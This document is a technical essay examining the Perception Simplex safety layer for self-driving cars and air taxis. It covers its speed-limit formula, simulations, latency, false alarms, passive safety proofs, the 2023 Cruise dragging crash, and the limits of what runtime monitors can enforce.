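The two weather figures in the table use Bansal and colleagues' rule of thumb for bad air. In clear air the sensor reaches 100 m, but it is certain to detect the 0.75 m obstacle only within 21 m. Bad air can therefore cut the sensor's range from 100 m to about 21 m without changing the speed limit.

The paper also gives a simpler rule, which is to drive at a third of the clear-air limit in haze and a tenth in dense fog. The resulting speeds, 5.9 and 1.8 m/s, are safe under the paper's assumptions but much slower than the full formula requires.

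Even the full formula probably exaggerates the effect of fog. The range rule treats absorption and scattering by the air as the only limits on the sensor. The attenuation coefficients behind it (0.1 for clear air, 10 for fog) are normally per kilometre, so clear air removes only about 1% of a beam's power over 100 m. The rule therefore implies that the sensor can't detect anything if it loses more than that 1%. Most of the loss over distance comes from the reflected light spreading out, so fog should shorten the range by much less than a factor of 100. The error makes the vehicle too slow rather than too fast, but engineers would want measured ranges before relying on these numbers.

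Fog can also reflect the beam back early, creating phantom obstacles. Bansal and colleagues cite measurements in fog with visibility between 13 and 45 m, where these reflections appeared within about a foot of the sensor. They expect the reflections to cause unnecessary emergency stops.

If visibility becomes too poor for any useful speed, the safety layer can signal the mission layer to pull over and stop. Finding a place to stop takes planning, which the safety layer cannot do, so this manoeuvre is not guaranteed.

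### When the brakes weaken

The formula treats $a$ as a constant, but grip changes with the road surface. A fixed value has to hold in the worst conditions the vehicle might meet, which makes the vehicle needlessly slow in all others. In the air-taxi study, Bansal and colleagues capped the aircraft's ideal deceleration at 4.69 m/s² for comfort, but could count on only 1.34 m/s² after allowing for a 6 m/s wind, a 10% heavier load and two failed engines.

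In their remedy, the flight controller continuously estimates the available deceleration. The safety layer keeps a short history of these estimates and uses the lowest. In simulation, this cut the time to land from 100 m by 34%.

It also means the guarantee can fail when braking power drops suddenly. The calculated speed limit drops at once, but the vehicle exceeds it until it has had time to slow down. Suppose a car at 17.7 m/s runs from dry road onto a surface where it can brake at only 4 m/s², just as a stationary obstacle comes within 21 m. It will hit the obstacle at about 12 m/s. A fixed worst-case value for braking power avoids this, provided that engineers have identified the true worst case. Bansal and colleagues admit that this is hard for an aircraft whose engines wear out.

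### The theorem

Theorem 4 of *Perception Simplex* connects the speed limit to the decision rule. A vehicle at or below the limit will stop before it reaches a stationary obstacle that the mission layer has missed. The full guarantee rests on these conditions:

- The obstacle does not move.
- The mission layer's list does not cover it, and a missed obstacle is the mission layer's only fault.
- The obstacle is at least as tall as the height used to calculate $D$, and it meets the detectability model's conditions on width, clear air and visible road in front of it.
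- The sensor has a clear view of it from the guaranteed detection distance onwards.
- The vehicle is at or below the speed limit when the obstacle comes within that distance.
- The brake command follows the sensor reading within time $L$.
- The brakes deliver at least the deceleration $a$ until the vehicle has stopped.
- The sensors work, and data passes between the layers in time and without loss.

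The safety layer is certain to detect the obstacle by the time it is at the guaranteed distance. In step 2 of the loop, the safety layer finds that the obstacle is missing from the mission layer's list, and in step 3 it finds that a collision is possible. The brakes come on within time $L$, and the vehicle needs at most $vL+v^2/(2a)$ to stop. When $v$ is at or below the limit, this stopping distance is no more than $D$, so the vehicle stops with at least the safety margin to spare.

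Bansal and colleagues describe the result as "deterministic fault tolerance". The argument uses no probabilities, so the theorem does not estimate how often its conditions hold on real roads.

If the mission layer's list covers an obstacle, the loop skips it and the theorem does not apply, even at walking pace. The theorem also requires obstacles to stay still, which excludes most traffic, although an obstacle that moves away only gives the vehicle more room.

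The safe speed also depends on how much of the road ahead is in view. If a broken-down car beyond a blind bend came into sight only 12 m ahead, the vehicle could stop in time only from 13.3 m/s or less, however good its LiDAR is, so the formula would have to use the 12 m.

### The simulation

Bansal and colleagues tested the design in the LGSVL simulator, with Apollo 5.0 driving a Lincoln MKZ towards another car parked in its path. Each run started at one of eight speeds, from 5 to 40 m/s, and one of ten distances, from 10 to 100 m. The team repeated each combination ten times in three configurations, for a total of 2,400 runs:

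- **Mission layer only.** Apollo drives without a safety layer.
- **Mission crash.** Apollo's software fails at the start, and the safety layer brakes immediately. This shows the best stop the simulated car can make.
- **Injected fault.** Apollo keeps running, but the team makes the safety layer treat the parked car as missing from Apollo's list. The safety layer brakes once it has detected the car.

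A run could end in a collision, a safe stop or a safe pass. The team excluded the 0.3% of runs in which the car became unstable and left the road, all of which had started at 35 or 40 m/s.

For every starting speed below 17.71 m/s, the worst result with the injected fault was the same as with immediate braking. The safety layer had to find the obstacle before it could brake, but in these runs that did not make the worst result any worse. Above that speed, the injected fault led to more collisions than immediate braking did.

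Some of the faster runs still ended in a safe stop. The team gives three reasons: the LiDAR often detects an obstacle from further away than the model guarantees, phantom detections sometimes triggered the brakes early, and Apollo slowed down by itself in runs with long starting distances. Braking too late to prevent a crash still makes it less severe. A car at 20 m/s that first detects the obstacle at 21 m will hit it at about 9 m/s, with roughly a fifth of its original kinetic energy.

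The results agree with the theorem, but they test the limit of 17.71 m/s loosely. Only three of the eight speeds (5, 10 and 15 m/s) are below it. At 15 m/s the car needs about 15.2 m to stop and has 21.1 m available, with almost 6 m to spare. The next speed, 20 m/s, is well over the limit, so a limit of 16 or 19 m/s would have fitted the results about as well.

Apollo's own braking may also have contributed to some of the safe stops below the limit. The injected fault affected only the safety layer's comparison, so Apollo could still detect the parked car and slow down for it, even though the test treated the mission layer as having failed.

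The group's 2026 experiments in CARLA, another driving simulator, avoid this problem. Bansal and colleagues recorded the mission layer's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle in the lane, so the mission layer drove as if nothing were there. Without a safety layer, the car hit the obstacle in all ten runs. With the braking layer of the reference design, it stopped in all ten. Ten runs of one scenario in clear daylight are a small sample, but the safety layer clearly caused the stops.

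### How long the safety layer takes

The figure of 17.71 m/s assumes that the brake command follows the sensor reading within 10 milliseconds. The simulation's own measurements contradict this. Bansal and colleagues report the following times:

| Safety layer component | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacle detection | 7.3 ms | 38.4 ms |
| Fault handlers (comparison, collision test, override) | 0.4 ms | 9.8 ms |

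The two worst cases add up to 48 ms, almost five times the assumed delay. Putting 0.048 s into the formula lowers the limit from 17.7 to 17.4 m/s. The change is small because the car covers less than a metre in that time.

Even a short delay in the safety layer affects what braking can guarantee. If the car drove at 17.71 m/s and the safety layer took 48 ms, the car would reach an obstacle first detected at 21.19 m while still moving at about 3 m/s.

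The measured times also exclude any wait for input. A LiDAR that turns ten times a second can add up to 100 ms, which lowers the limit to 16.7 m/s. In the CARLA tests the LiDAR supplied only two readings a second, and a half-second wait would lower the limit to the 14.4 m/s in the earlier table. Any time the brakes need to reach full force also lowers the limit.

The theorem needs a delay that the software can never exceed, but a later run could exceed the longest measured delay. The air-taxi paper assumes a safety layer with hard deadlines, which would provide such a bound, but the 2022 simulations did not isolate the safety layer from the mission layer.

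### The cost of false alarms

The safety layer can brake for phantoms, for obstacles that the mission layer is slow to list, and for missed obstacles that are not in the vehicle's way. Stops of the third kind are likely because the collision test uses wide circles.

Bansal and colleagues measured their cost in a second CARLA experiment. They put the obstacle in a neighbouring lane, close to the car's own, and again replayed commands from an empty road. No design hit it, since it was never in the way. They compared the mission layer alone, the braking layer of the reference design, and a new version that takes lane positions into account:

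| Design | Routes completed | Average time for completed routes |
|---|---|---|
| Mission layer alone | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Braking layer | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Braking layer with lane information | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

The braking layer stopped the car in nine runs out of ten for an obstacle the car could have driven past. The experiment ended each run at the first full stop, so it does not show how long the car would have stayed there. The experiment also made the mission layer miss the obstacle in every run. How much of a problem unnecessary stops would be on a real road depends on how often the mission layer misses harmless objects, which these runs did not measure.

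The new version divides the road into three zones. It brakes for a missed obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything further away. In the three runs it failed to complete, the lane data placed the obstacle slightly inside the car's own lane.

The lane positions come from the mission layer, so the safety layer now depends on unverified software. Bansal and colleagues argue that this leaves the original guarantee intact, because it already holds only if a missed obstacle is the only fault. If lane detection also fails, neither version guarantees anything.

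The two versions do differ in how much protection is left when both fail. Let $f_1$ be the probability that a lane-detection fault leads to unsafe behaviour by itself, $f_2$ the probability that a missed obstacle does so when there is no safety layer, and $f_3$ the probability that the lane fault also misleads the safety layer. When both faults are present, the probability of unsafe behaviour is

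$$\begin{aligned}
\text{braking layer:}\quad & f_1\\
\text{with lane information:}\quad & f_1+f_2f_3(1-f_1)\\
\text{no safety layer:}\quad & f_1+f_2(1-f_1).
\end{aligned}$$

The new version falls between the other two. How much this matters depends on how often the two faults coincide. Bansal and colleagues treat lane detection and obstacle detection as independent because neither uses the other's output. But in their test, a single network produced both from the same camera and LiDAR input, so one bad input could corrupt both at once.

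They regard false alarms in general as a loss of performance and comfort that endangers no one. That is reasonable for their experiments, where the car and the obstacle were alone on the road. With another vehicle close behind, a needless emergency stop could cause a collision.

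## When stopping does not keep the vehicle safe

The braking guarantee for stationary obstacles is that the vehicle will stop before hitting them. If nothing else is moving nearby, the danger is then over. In traffic, the stopped vehicle is itself an obstacle, and its safety depends on where it stopped and whether other drivers can avoid it.

### Inevitable collision states

Fraichard and Asama (2004), in *Inevitable collision states*, defined such a state as one from which a collision eventually happens, whatever path the robot takes from then on. Let $x$ be the vehicle's state (its position, heading and speed) and $u$ a possible sequence of future steering, throttle and brake commands. Write $x_u(t)$ for the state those commands lead to after time $t$, and $C(t)$ for the states in which the vehicle would be touching an obstacle at that time. Then $x$ is an inevitable collision state if

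$$\forall u\ \exists t\ge 0:\ x_u(t)\in C(t).$$

Because $C(t)$ changes with time, the definition covers moving obstacles as well as fixed ones.

*The region of inevitable collision*, a section of Steven LaValle's textbook on planning, gives the example of a vehicle driving at 100 km/h towards a large wall 2 m away. The vehicle has not hit anything yet, but no command can prevent the crash. The region of such states grows quickly with speed. A car that can only brake, at 7.5 m/s², will hit the wall if it starts braking less than 1.7 m away at 5 m/s, or less than 51 m away at 100 km/h.

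All other states belong to the safe set if the vehicle may use every manoeuvre it can physically perform. A safety layer that can only brake has a smaller safe set, because steering would prevent some collisions that braking cannot.

A vehicle at rest can also be in an inevitable collision state. Suppose a car has stopped across a lane and a truck 10 m away is approaching at 15 m/s. If the truck keeps going, it will arrive in about 0.7 seconds, and the car cannot move out of the way in that time. But the truck driver might brake or swerve. To apply the definition exactly, the safety layer would need to predict exactly how every other vehicle will move, so practical guarantees for robots among moving obstacles are usually weaker.

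### Static, passive and passive friendly safety

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved several guarantees of this kind for wheeled robots:

- **Static safety.** The robot never hits a stationary obstacle. The proof assumes that no obstacle moves.
- **Passive safety.** The robot never collides with anything while it is moving. If something hits it, the robot is already at rest. The proof assumes a known maximum speed $V$ for obstacles.
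- **Passive friendly safety.** The robot also stops far enough away for a moving obstacle to stop before reaching it. This adds the assumptions that the obstacle can brake at $b_o$ or harder and that it reacts within time $\tau$.

In the model, the robot makes a new decision at least once every $\varepsilon$ seconds. It may always brake, with deceleration $b$, and it may stay put if it has already stopped. It may choose a new curve and accelerate, at up to $A$, only if its distance $d$ to every obstacle passes a test. The test assumes the worst case, in which the robot accelerates fully until its next decision and then has to brake. With $v$ as the robot's present speed, the test for static safety is

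$$d>d_{\text{static}}=v\varepsilon+\frac{A\varepsilon^2}{2}+\frac{(v+A\varepsilon)^2}{2b}.$$

The first two terms give the distance covered before the next decision. The last is the braking distance from the speed reached by then.

The robot needs at most $\varepsilon+(v+A\varepsilon)/b$ seconds to stop. A moving obstacle could spend all of that time coming straight at it, so passive safety requires

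$$d>d_{\text{passive}}=d_{\text{static}}+V\left(\varepsilon+\frac{v+A\varepsilon}{b}\right).$$

Passive friendly safety adds the obstacle's own stopping distance:

$$d>d_{\text{passive}}+\tau V+\frac{V^2}{2b_o}.$$

The table applies the three tests to a car at 15 m/s that can accelerate at 3 m/s², brake at 7.5 m/s² and make a decision every 0.1 seconds. The other car has the same speed and brakes, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react.

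| Guarantee | Distance needed |
|---|---|
| Static safety | 17 m |
| Passive safety | 49 m |
| Passive friendly safety | 87 m |

Mitsch and colleagues checked their proofs with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for systems that combine discrete decisions with continuous motion. The proofs use symbols instead of numbers, so they hold for any speed, braking power or reaction time. For static safety, the main step is to show that $d>v^2/(2b)$ always holds, which means that the robot has room to brake. If this is true before a decision, it is still true after any permitted choice. The team also proved versions of passive safety that allow for weak brakes and for errors in measured position and speed, but these versions require longer distances.

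Passive safety has a loophole, which is easiest to see in its formal statement:

$$v\neq 0\ \rightarrow\ d>0.$$

Once the robot has stopped, $v$ is zero and the formula stays true, even if a truck then runs into the robot. Mitsch and colleagues write that passive safety lets the robot "go kamikaze and stop in unsafe places". A proof of passive friendly safety partly addresses this by showing that the obstacle has at least one way to stop in time, but it does not show that the obstacle will stop. If the other driver fails to brake, Mitsch and colleagues count the robot as safe and the driver as responsible.

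Allowing for moving obstacles makes a robot much slower. In one of the team's examples, a small robot passing through a door with 0.25 m of clearance may drive at 0.61 m/s if nothing else moves, but at only 0.12 m/s if obstacles can move at 1 m/s. (The paper's list of minimum distances for passive safety seems to repeat the static figures by mistake. For the same robot at 1 m/s, it gives 0.61 m, while the formula gives 1.70 m.)

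The reference design would also need a lower speed limit. Its limit of 17.7 m/s assumes the missed obstacle is standing still 21 m away. If the obstacle might be a car approaching at 15 m/s, passive safety lowers the limit to about 8.2 m/s (29 km/h). Passive friendly safety is impossible at any speed, because the oncoming driver in the table needs 37.5 m to stop and the safety layer is guaranteed to detect the car only once it is within 21 m.

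### A perfect stop and then a crash

Suppose the inattentive driver of an oncoming car drifts into the vehicle's lane 60 m ahead, and the mission layer misses the car. Both vehicles are travelling at 15 m/s. The safety layer detects the car at once, and the brakes come on after 0.1 seconds. The vehicle stops 2.1 seconds after detection, having covered 16.5 m. By then the other car has covered 31.5 m and is 12 m away. If its driver looks up only then, the car hits the stationary vehicle 0.8 seconds later, still at 15 m/s.

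The vehicle braked as well as it could, and it satisfied the condition for passive safety. Braking also helped, since the two would otherwise have collided at a closing speed of 30 m/s.

Stopping can also cause a collision. Suppose a vehicle 4.5 m long is crossing a junction at 10 m/s, with its front 2 m short of a lane 3.5 m wide. A car in that lane is 30 m away and approaching at 15 m/s. If the vehicle keeps going, it clears the lane in one second, and the other car passes behind it a second later. If the safety layer instead brakes for a phantom obstacle, the vehicle stops after 1.3 seconds with its body across almost the whole lane. If the other driver takes 1.5 seconds to react to the braking, the car will hit the vehicle at about 10.6 m/s. The earlier calculation treated a false alarm only as lost time, so it leaves out crashes like this one.

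### The car behind

A vehicle that stops for an obstacle ahead may also be hit from behind. Suppose it brakes from 15 m/s at 7.5 m/s², with another car following 15 m behind at the same speed. The vehicle stops in 15 m, so the following driver has 30 m to stop. With equally good brakes and a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, the driver needs 37.5 m and hits the vehicle at about 10.6 m/s. When speeds and brakes are equal, avoiding a collision requires a gap at least as long as the distance the following car covers during the reaction time, here 22.5 m.

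Gentler braking would reduce the speed of the rear collision. If the safety layer detects the obstacle 21 m ahead, the vehicle can stop in time by decelerating at about 5.4 m/s², and the car behind would then hit it at about 5 m/s. But the safety layer in the reference design always brakes fully, and its decision rule does not account for following traffic when it brakes for something ahead.

The rule could even make the vehicle brake because of a car behind it. The circles in the collision test grow in every direction, so a missed car 15 m behind would count as dangerous and trigger the brakes. *Software may cause unexpected braking* (2024) is a recall notice for 1,194 vehicles from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, whose software could likewise brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist approached from behind. The notice does not explain why the software braked.

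Mitsch and colleagues recognise that, under passive safety, a robot may have to stop for an obstacle close behind it when driving away would be better. They therefore define passive orientation safety, which makes the robot responsible only for obstacles within its field of view. The robot must be able to stop before leaving the area it can see, much as the reference design must stop within its guaranteed detection distance. Anything that comes from outside the robot's field of view is responsible for avoiding it. This suits roads with lanes, where drivers are expected to keep their distance, but it does not protect the passengers from a driver who follows too closely.

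### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. According to Fortune (2024), it then tried to pull over with the woman pinned underneath and dragged her 20 feet (6 m), causing severe injuries, which she survived.

In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024), Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, reconstructed the sequence from reports that Cruise commissioned.

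| Time after impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph (30 km/h) |
| 1.78 s | It comes to rest |
| 1.83 s | It starts to pull over, reaching up to 7.7 mph (12 km/h) |
| 3.8 s | A front wheel spins because the pedestrian's body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 s | Remote staff connect and see the robotaxi already pulling over |
| 5.8 s | The software responds to the wheel slip by slowing gradually |
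| 8.8 s | The robotaxi comes to rest again |

Without the wheel slip, the manoeuvre might have continued for up to 100 feet (30 m).

According to Fox Business's *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the technical investigation found that the software failed to locate the woman, misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and was wrong about the car's own position. It failed to locate her even though her lower legs were visible to a side camera throughout. The software classified the crash as a side impact, and Cruise had programmed the car to pull over after side impacts.

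The pull-over was meant to reach what the industry calls a minimal risk condition. Koopman points out that the standard that defines the term requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, not the lowest possible risk. In this case, the car would have been much safer for others if it had stayed in the lane where it first stopped.

Cruise recalled the software the following month. The recall affected 950 vehicles, according to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* describes the fault as pulling over after a crash when the car should have stayed where it was.

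The safety layer in the reference design would probably not have prevented the dragging. A roof-mounted LiDAR like the Waymo sensor cannot detect a person under the car, because its lowest beam reaches the road 6.7 m away. Once a person disappears from the safety layer's list, the decision rule stops braking for them and passes the mission layer's command through. To keep the car still, the safety layer would need sensors near the ground or a rule that holds the brakes after any collision.

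Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote staff before moving, even if it blocks traffic. In *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he suggests that Cruise may have made the car pull over immediately because the public had criticized robotaxis for blocking lanes. San Francisco's emergency services had complained dozens of times about blocked roads and disruption at emergency scenes. But his explanation of Cruise's choice is conjecture, since the only reason the investigators give is the wish to reach a minimal risk condition.

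### Stalled robotaxis

Robotaxis still block roads. Waymo now operates in 15 US cities, and The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that its cars keep encountering situations they aren't prepared for. After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, Waymo cars idled in San Francisco traffic until their batteries ran out. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that they blocked traffic for hours. *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*, from the incident registry The Machine Record, adds that crews had to tow some of the cars and that nobody reported injuries.

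In November 2026, several Waymo cars stalled in traffic when heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco, in some places three feet deep. Slashdot's *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded* (2026) cites the local news site SFist. Stopping short of deep water is sensible for the car and its passengers, but it can leave the traffic behind them stuck.

None of these reports attributes a stall to a safety layer, and the July cars stopped because they had no power. The reports are still evidence of what happens around a stationary vehicle, whatever the cause.

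A stalled car satisfies passive safety. Mitsch and colleagues note that a robot that never moves is trivially safe, so they also proved that their robots can make progress. To prove that a robot can cross an intersection, they had to assume that the other vehicle never drops below a minimum speed, because otherwise it could block the way forever. A robotaxi that stalls in a junction breaks that assumption for the vehicles waiting to cross. If an ambulance is waiting behind it, the delay may cause harm even without a collision.

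### Landing an air taxi

A stopped car stays in place without doing anything, but an aircraft must produce thrust equal to its weight to hover. Bansal and colleagues therefore replaced braking with stopping and hovering in the 2023 version of the reference design for air taxis. The aircraft lands vertically and needs more thrust than its weight to slow its descent. Its greatest deceleration in still air is $F_{\max}/m-g$, where $F_{\max}$ is its maximum thrust, $m$ is its mass and $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity.

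The simulated aircraft had an ideal deceleration of 4.69 m/s², so its thrust was about one and a half times its weight. If it lost a third of that thrust, it could no longer slow its descent or hover. A car that loses a third of its braking power can still stop, but needs a longer distance.

This is why the aircraft's speed limit uses a live estimate of the available deceleration. To produce it, the flight controller predicts the vertical speed from a model of the aircraft and compares it with the measured speed. A difference means that some force is missing from the model, such as a gust, extra weight or a failing engine. The controller updates its estimate of that force, $\bar\sigma$, every 5 milliseconds, filters out rapid fluctuations and calculates

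$$\bar a_{\max}=\frac{F_{\max}+\bar\sigma}{m}-g.$$

A downward force makes $\bar\sigma$ negative and reduces the result. In the simulation, with disturbances similar to a 3 m/s wind, the deceleration used for the speed limit averaged 4.25 m/s², about three times the fixed worst case. If we ignore the delay, the safe speed grows with the square root of the deceleration, so the aircraft could descend about 1.8 times as fast. This explains the shorter landing time.

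Obstacle detection also had to change. The LiDAR is underneath the aircraft, and its lowest beam points straight down. The detection algorithm treats whatever this beam hits as the ground, even if it is an object on the landing spot. The safety layer therefore compares the beam's reading with the aircraft's known height above the landing spot, and detects an obstacle if the reading is too short by more than a set amount.

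Bansal and colleagues also simplified the detectability model by requiring at least two neighbouring readings from each obstacle. If readings are 1° apart in both directions, an obstacle 1 m across is certain to be detected within about 29 m. The comparison with the mission layer's list now uses a flat surface facing the aircraft instead of a line on the road, because the aircraft can also hit things above or below it.

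The design also includes an ordinary Simplex switch for the flight controller, in which the simpler controller follows the mission layer's path. The team did not implement or test this part because it is well established for aircraft.

In the simulations, the aircraft began its descent 100 m above the landing spot, with an obstacle at a height of 50 m in some runs:

| Position of the obstacle | Result |
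|---|---|
| None | Landed |
| Directly below the aircraft | Stopped and hovered above it |
| 2 m to one side, still in the landing path | Stopped and hovered |
| 3 m to one side, outside the landing path | Landed normally |

No run ended in a collision. When the obstacle was directly below, the safety layer detected it early but waited to brake until the remaining distance was close to the stopping distance. This gave the mission layer as much time as possible to find the obstacle and fly around it.

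The tests covered only part of the design. They ran without a mission layer, so the team treated every obstacle that the safety layer found as one the mission layer had missed. The reported scenarios also leave out a sudden loss of thrust, which is the most dangerous case for a live estimate.

Hovering is also a less complete fallback than parking. If the mission layer detects the obstacle, or the obstacle moves away, the safety layer hands back control and the landing continues. Otherwise the aircraft has to hover until a person brings it down. Hovering uses power, so that person has to act before the power runs out, and the guarantee does not cover what happens if nobody does.

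## When the obstacle is seen and the path is still wrong

If the mission layer has a broken-down car on its list of obstacles and steers into it anyway, the safety layer of the reference design does not brake. Bansal and colleagues explain that the safety layer has no planning or control of its own, so it cannot check whether a mission layer with a correct list has chosen the best path.

### The deer

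In their example, a deer jumps in front of the vehicle. While the deer is missing from the mission layer's list of obstacles, the safety layer brakes, which also gives the mission layer more time to find the deer and plan a way round it. Once the deer is on the list, the safety layer stops overriding the mission layer, even if the vehicle then hits the deer.

Suppose the vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s and the deer lands 10 m ahead. If the brakes come on after 0.1 seconds and stay on, the vehicle hits the deer at about 9.9 m/s. If instead the mission layer lists the deer after 0.3 seconds of braking and its planner then holds the speed steady, the vehicle hits it at about 12.8 m/s, with roughly two-thirds more kinetic energy.

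Bansal and colleagues accept this because hitting the deer may be the best option left. Avoiding it could cause a more serious collision with another vehicle, and the safety layer cannot determine whether it would. They therefore allow an override only for a fault that the safety layer can identify, and expect engineers to add checks for other faults later.

| Obstacle on the mission layer's list? | Mission layer's path | What the safety layer does |
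|---|---|---|
| No | Hits the obstacle | Brakes |
| No | Clears the obstacle by luck | Brakes if its collision test flags the obstacle |
| Yes | Clears the obstacle | Nothing |
| Yes | Hits the obstacle by mistake | Nothing |
| Yes | Hits the obstacle to avoid something worse | Nothing |

In both of the last two rows, the safety layer has the same information, which is that an obstacle is listed and the vehicle is heading for it. Braking would be right in one case but might be wrong in the other.

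### Three questions about a path

"Is this path wrong?" can mean several things, and some are much harder to answer than others.

The easiest version is whether the path leads to a collision. Let $V_p(t)$ be the space the vehicle would occupy at time $t$ if it followed path $p$, and $O(t)$ the space the obstacles would occupy. The path is free of collisions up to time $T$ if

$$\forall t\in[0,T]:\ V_p(t)\cap O(t)=\emptyset.$$

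Checking the path against stationary obstacles requires only geometry. If the obstacles are moving, the check also requires a prediction of $O(t)$, and its result is only as reliable as that prediction. In both cases, there is only one path to check.

A harder question is whether the vehicle could still have avoided the collision, or was already in an inevitable collision state. The answer depends on every manoeuvre $u$ it could have performed. Finding one that avoids the collision is enough to show that it was avoidable, but showing that it was inevitable requires ruling out all of them. With five steering angles, five levels of braking or throttle and a new choice every half second, a vehicle has about 244 million possible manoeuvres in three seconds. Planning software uses shortcuts to search such a space, but the search is still planning, and the safety layer was built to work without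 planning.

The hardest question is whether the path was the best one available. It needs a cost $J$ that puts different outcomes on one scale, such as an injured deer, a damaged car, a small chance of a head-on collision and a late arrival. The path is best if

$$\forall u:\ J(p)\le J(u).$$

Here the search has to cover the possible manoeuvres and compare their values of $J$. Somebody has to choose $J$, because no sensor can measure how much risk to the passengers is acceptable to spare a deer or a pedestrian, so two engineers with the same data and perfect predictions could still disagree about the best path.

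Bansal and colleagues' statement is about the last question. Their safety layer doesn't try to answer the first question either, although that would be much easier.

### What a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) identifies which rules a monitor can enforce by watching a program run and stopping it before it breaks one. The paper is about computer security, but its result covers any system that a monitor watches step by step. Schneider adds that replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one, as an override does, makes no material difference.

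Such a monitor sees one run and does not know what comes next. It therefore has to judge each run by itself, and it has to reject a bad run after a finite number of steps. Schneider shows that the only rules it can enforce are safety properties, which say that some bad thing never happens. Write $\Gamma$ for the set of acceptable runs, $\sigma$ for a run, $\sigma[..i]$ for its first $i$ steps and $\tau$ for any continuation. Then $\Gamma$ is a safety property if, for every run $\sigma$,

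$$\sigma\notin\Gamma\ \Rightarrow\ \exists i\ \forall\tau:\ \sigma[..i]\,\tau\notin\Gamma.$$

Under a rule of this kind, every unacceptable run contains a point after which nothing can make it acceptable. "The vehicle never hits an obstacle" is one example, since no later driving can undo a crash.

A monitor cannot enforce the rule "the vehicle eventually reaches its destination". However long a vehicle has been stuck in traffic, it might still arrive, so the monitor can never detect a violation. Computer scientists call rules that require something good to happen eventually liveness properties. Adding a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. In Schneider's example of access to a shared resource, a monitor cannot enforce "nobody waits forever", but "nobody waits longer than a set time" has a definite moment of failure. For the same reason, a monitor could detect that a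 robotaxi has blocked a junction for more than a minute, though it might not be able to clear the junction.

"The vehicle took the best path" is neither kind of rule, because it compares the run with others that never took place. Schneider gives a similar example from information flow. Whether a program leaks a secret through its output depends partly on what the output would have been with a different secret, so nobody can tell from a single run. Likewise, a recording may show a vehicle braking and hitting a deer at 10 m/s, but it can't show whether swerving left would have been better, because that depends on what would have happened in the left lane.

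A safety layer with more information might still be able to judge a path. Schneider's limit applies to monitors that have only the steps of the current run. He leaves out mechanisms that also have information about alternative runs, and calls the extra power this gives them an open question. A safety layer with a model of the vehicle and the road could compute what a swerve would have done, but it would then be doing the planner's work, and engineers would have to verify the model and the search as well.

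A monitor also cannot enforce every safety property. Schneider's monitor halts a program before the forbidden step, but a safety layer cannot stop a moving car instantly, and it cannot stop an oncoming truck at all. If its rule were "never hit an obstacle", it would brake too late. It needs a stricter rule, such as "never come closer to an obstacle than the stopping distance". Schneider points out that a stricter rule also enforces the original one, but may forbid runs that were acceptable. At the extreme, a rule that forbids every run is never broken, but the car can never drive.

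### Braking for obstacles the planner has seen

A safety layer could follow the stricter rule of braking whenever the gap to a stationary obstacle ahead falls to the stopping distance, whether or not the mission layer has seen the obstacle. At 15 m/s, with the braking power and delay from the group's simulation, the stopping distance is about 15.2 m.

The reference design already has its own LiDAR detections, the speed and the braking power, which are all this calculation needs. So the fact that it doesn't respond to listed obstacles is partly a design choice. The safety layer can't determine whether the mission layer's path is the best one, but it could stop the vehicle from driving straight into a parked car that both layers have detected.

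The braking proof would stay almost the same. The decision rule would no longer compare lists, and the guarantee would also cover obstacles that the mission layer had detected. The conditions on the sensor, the brakes, the speed and the stationary obstacle would still apply.

The rule would still leave a gap, because it needs a definition of "ahead", and the simplest is a corridor as wide as the vehicle. If a car is parked beside that corridor, 5 m further on, and the planner suddenly steers towards it, the car enters the corridor with only 5 m left and the vehicle hits it at about 12 m/s. A wider corridor would catch this case, but it would also make the vehicle brake for every parked car it passes. The mission layer's planned path would show where the vehicle is about to go, but part of the safety check would then rely on the planner. The group's 2026 version already has a similar dependence,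 because it uses the mission layer's lane positions to decide which missed obstacles are dangerous.

Even with a narrow corridor, the rule would block some good manoeuvres. To pass a broken-down car, a vehicle might shift 2 m sideways at a gentle 1 m/s². At 15 m/s, this takes 2 seconds and 30 m. If the planner starts the shift 30 m from the car, the safety layer brakes when the gap falls to 15.2 m, because the vehicle has moved only about half a metre sideways, even though the manoeuvre would have worked. The planner would have to pull out 45 m before the car. Engineers could design a planner to do that, and many drivers would prefer it.

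Emergencies are harder. A hard swerve of 2 m at 5 m/s² takes about 0.9 seconds, so the distance it needs grows in proportion to speed, while the stopping distance grows with the square of speed:

| Speed | Distance to stop | Distance to swerve |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 6.8 m | 8.9 m |
| 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 15.2 m | 13.4 m |
| 25 m/s (90 km/h) | 41.9 m | 22.4 m |

A vehicle travelling at 25 m/s cannot stop in time for an obstacle that first comes into view 30 m ahead, but it could steer around it. Under the rule, it would brake at once and hit the obstacle at about 13 m/s. Below about 13 m/s, stopping takes less room than swerving, so the rule would rarely prevent a necessary swerve. These figures ignore the time the steering takes to respond and the need to straighten up afterwards, both of which favour braking. They also assume that the next lane is empty. The case for braking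 regardless is therefore stronger in towns than on fast roads.

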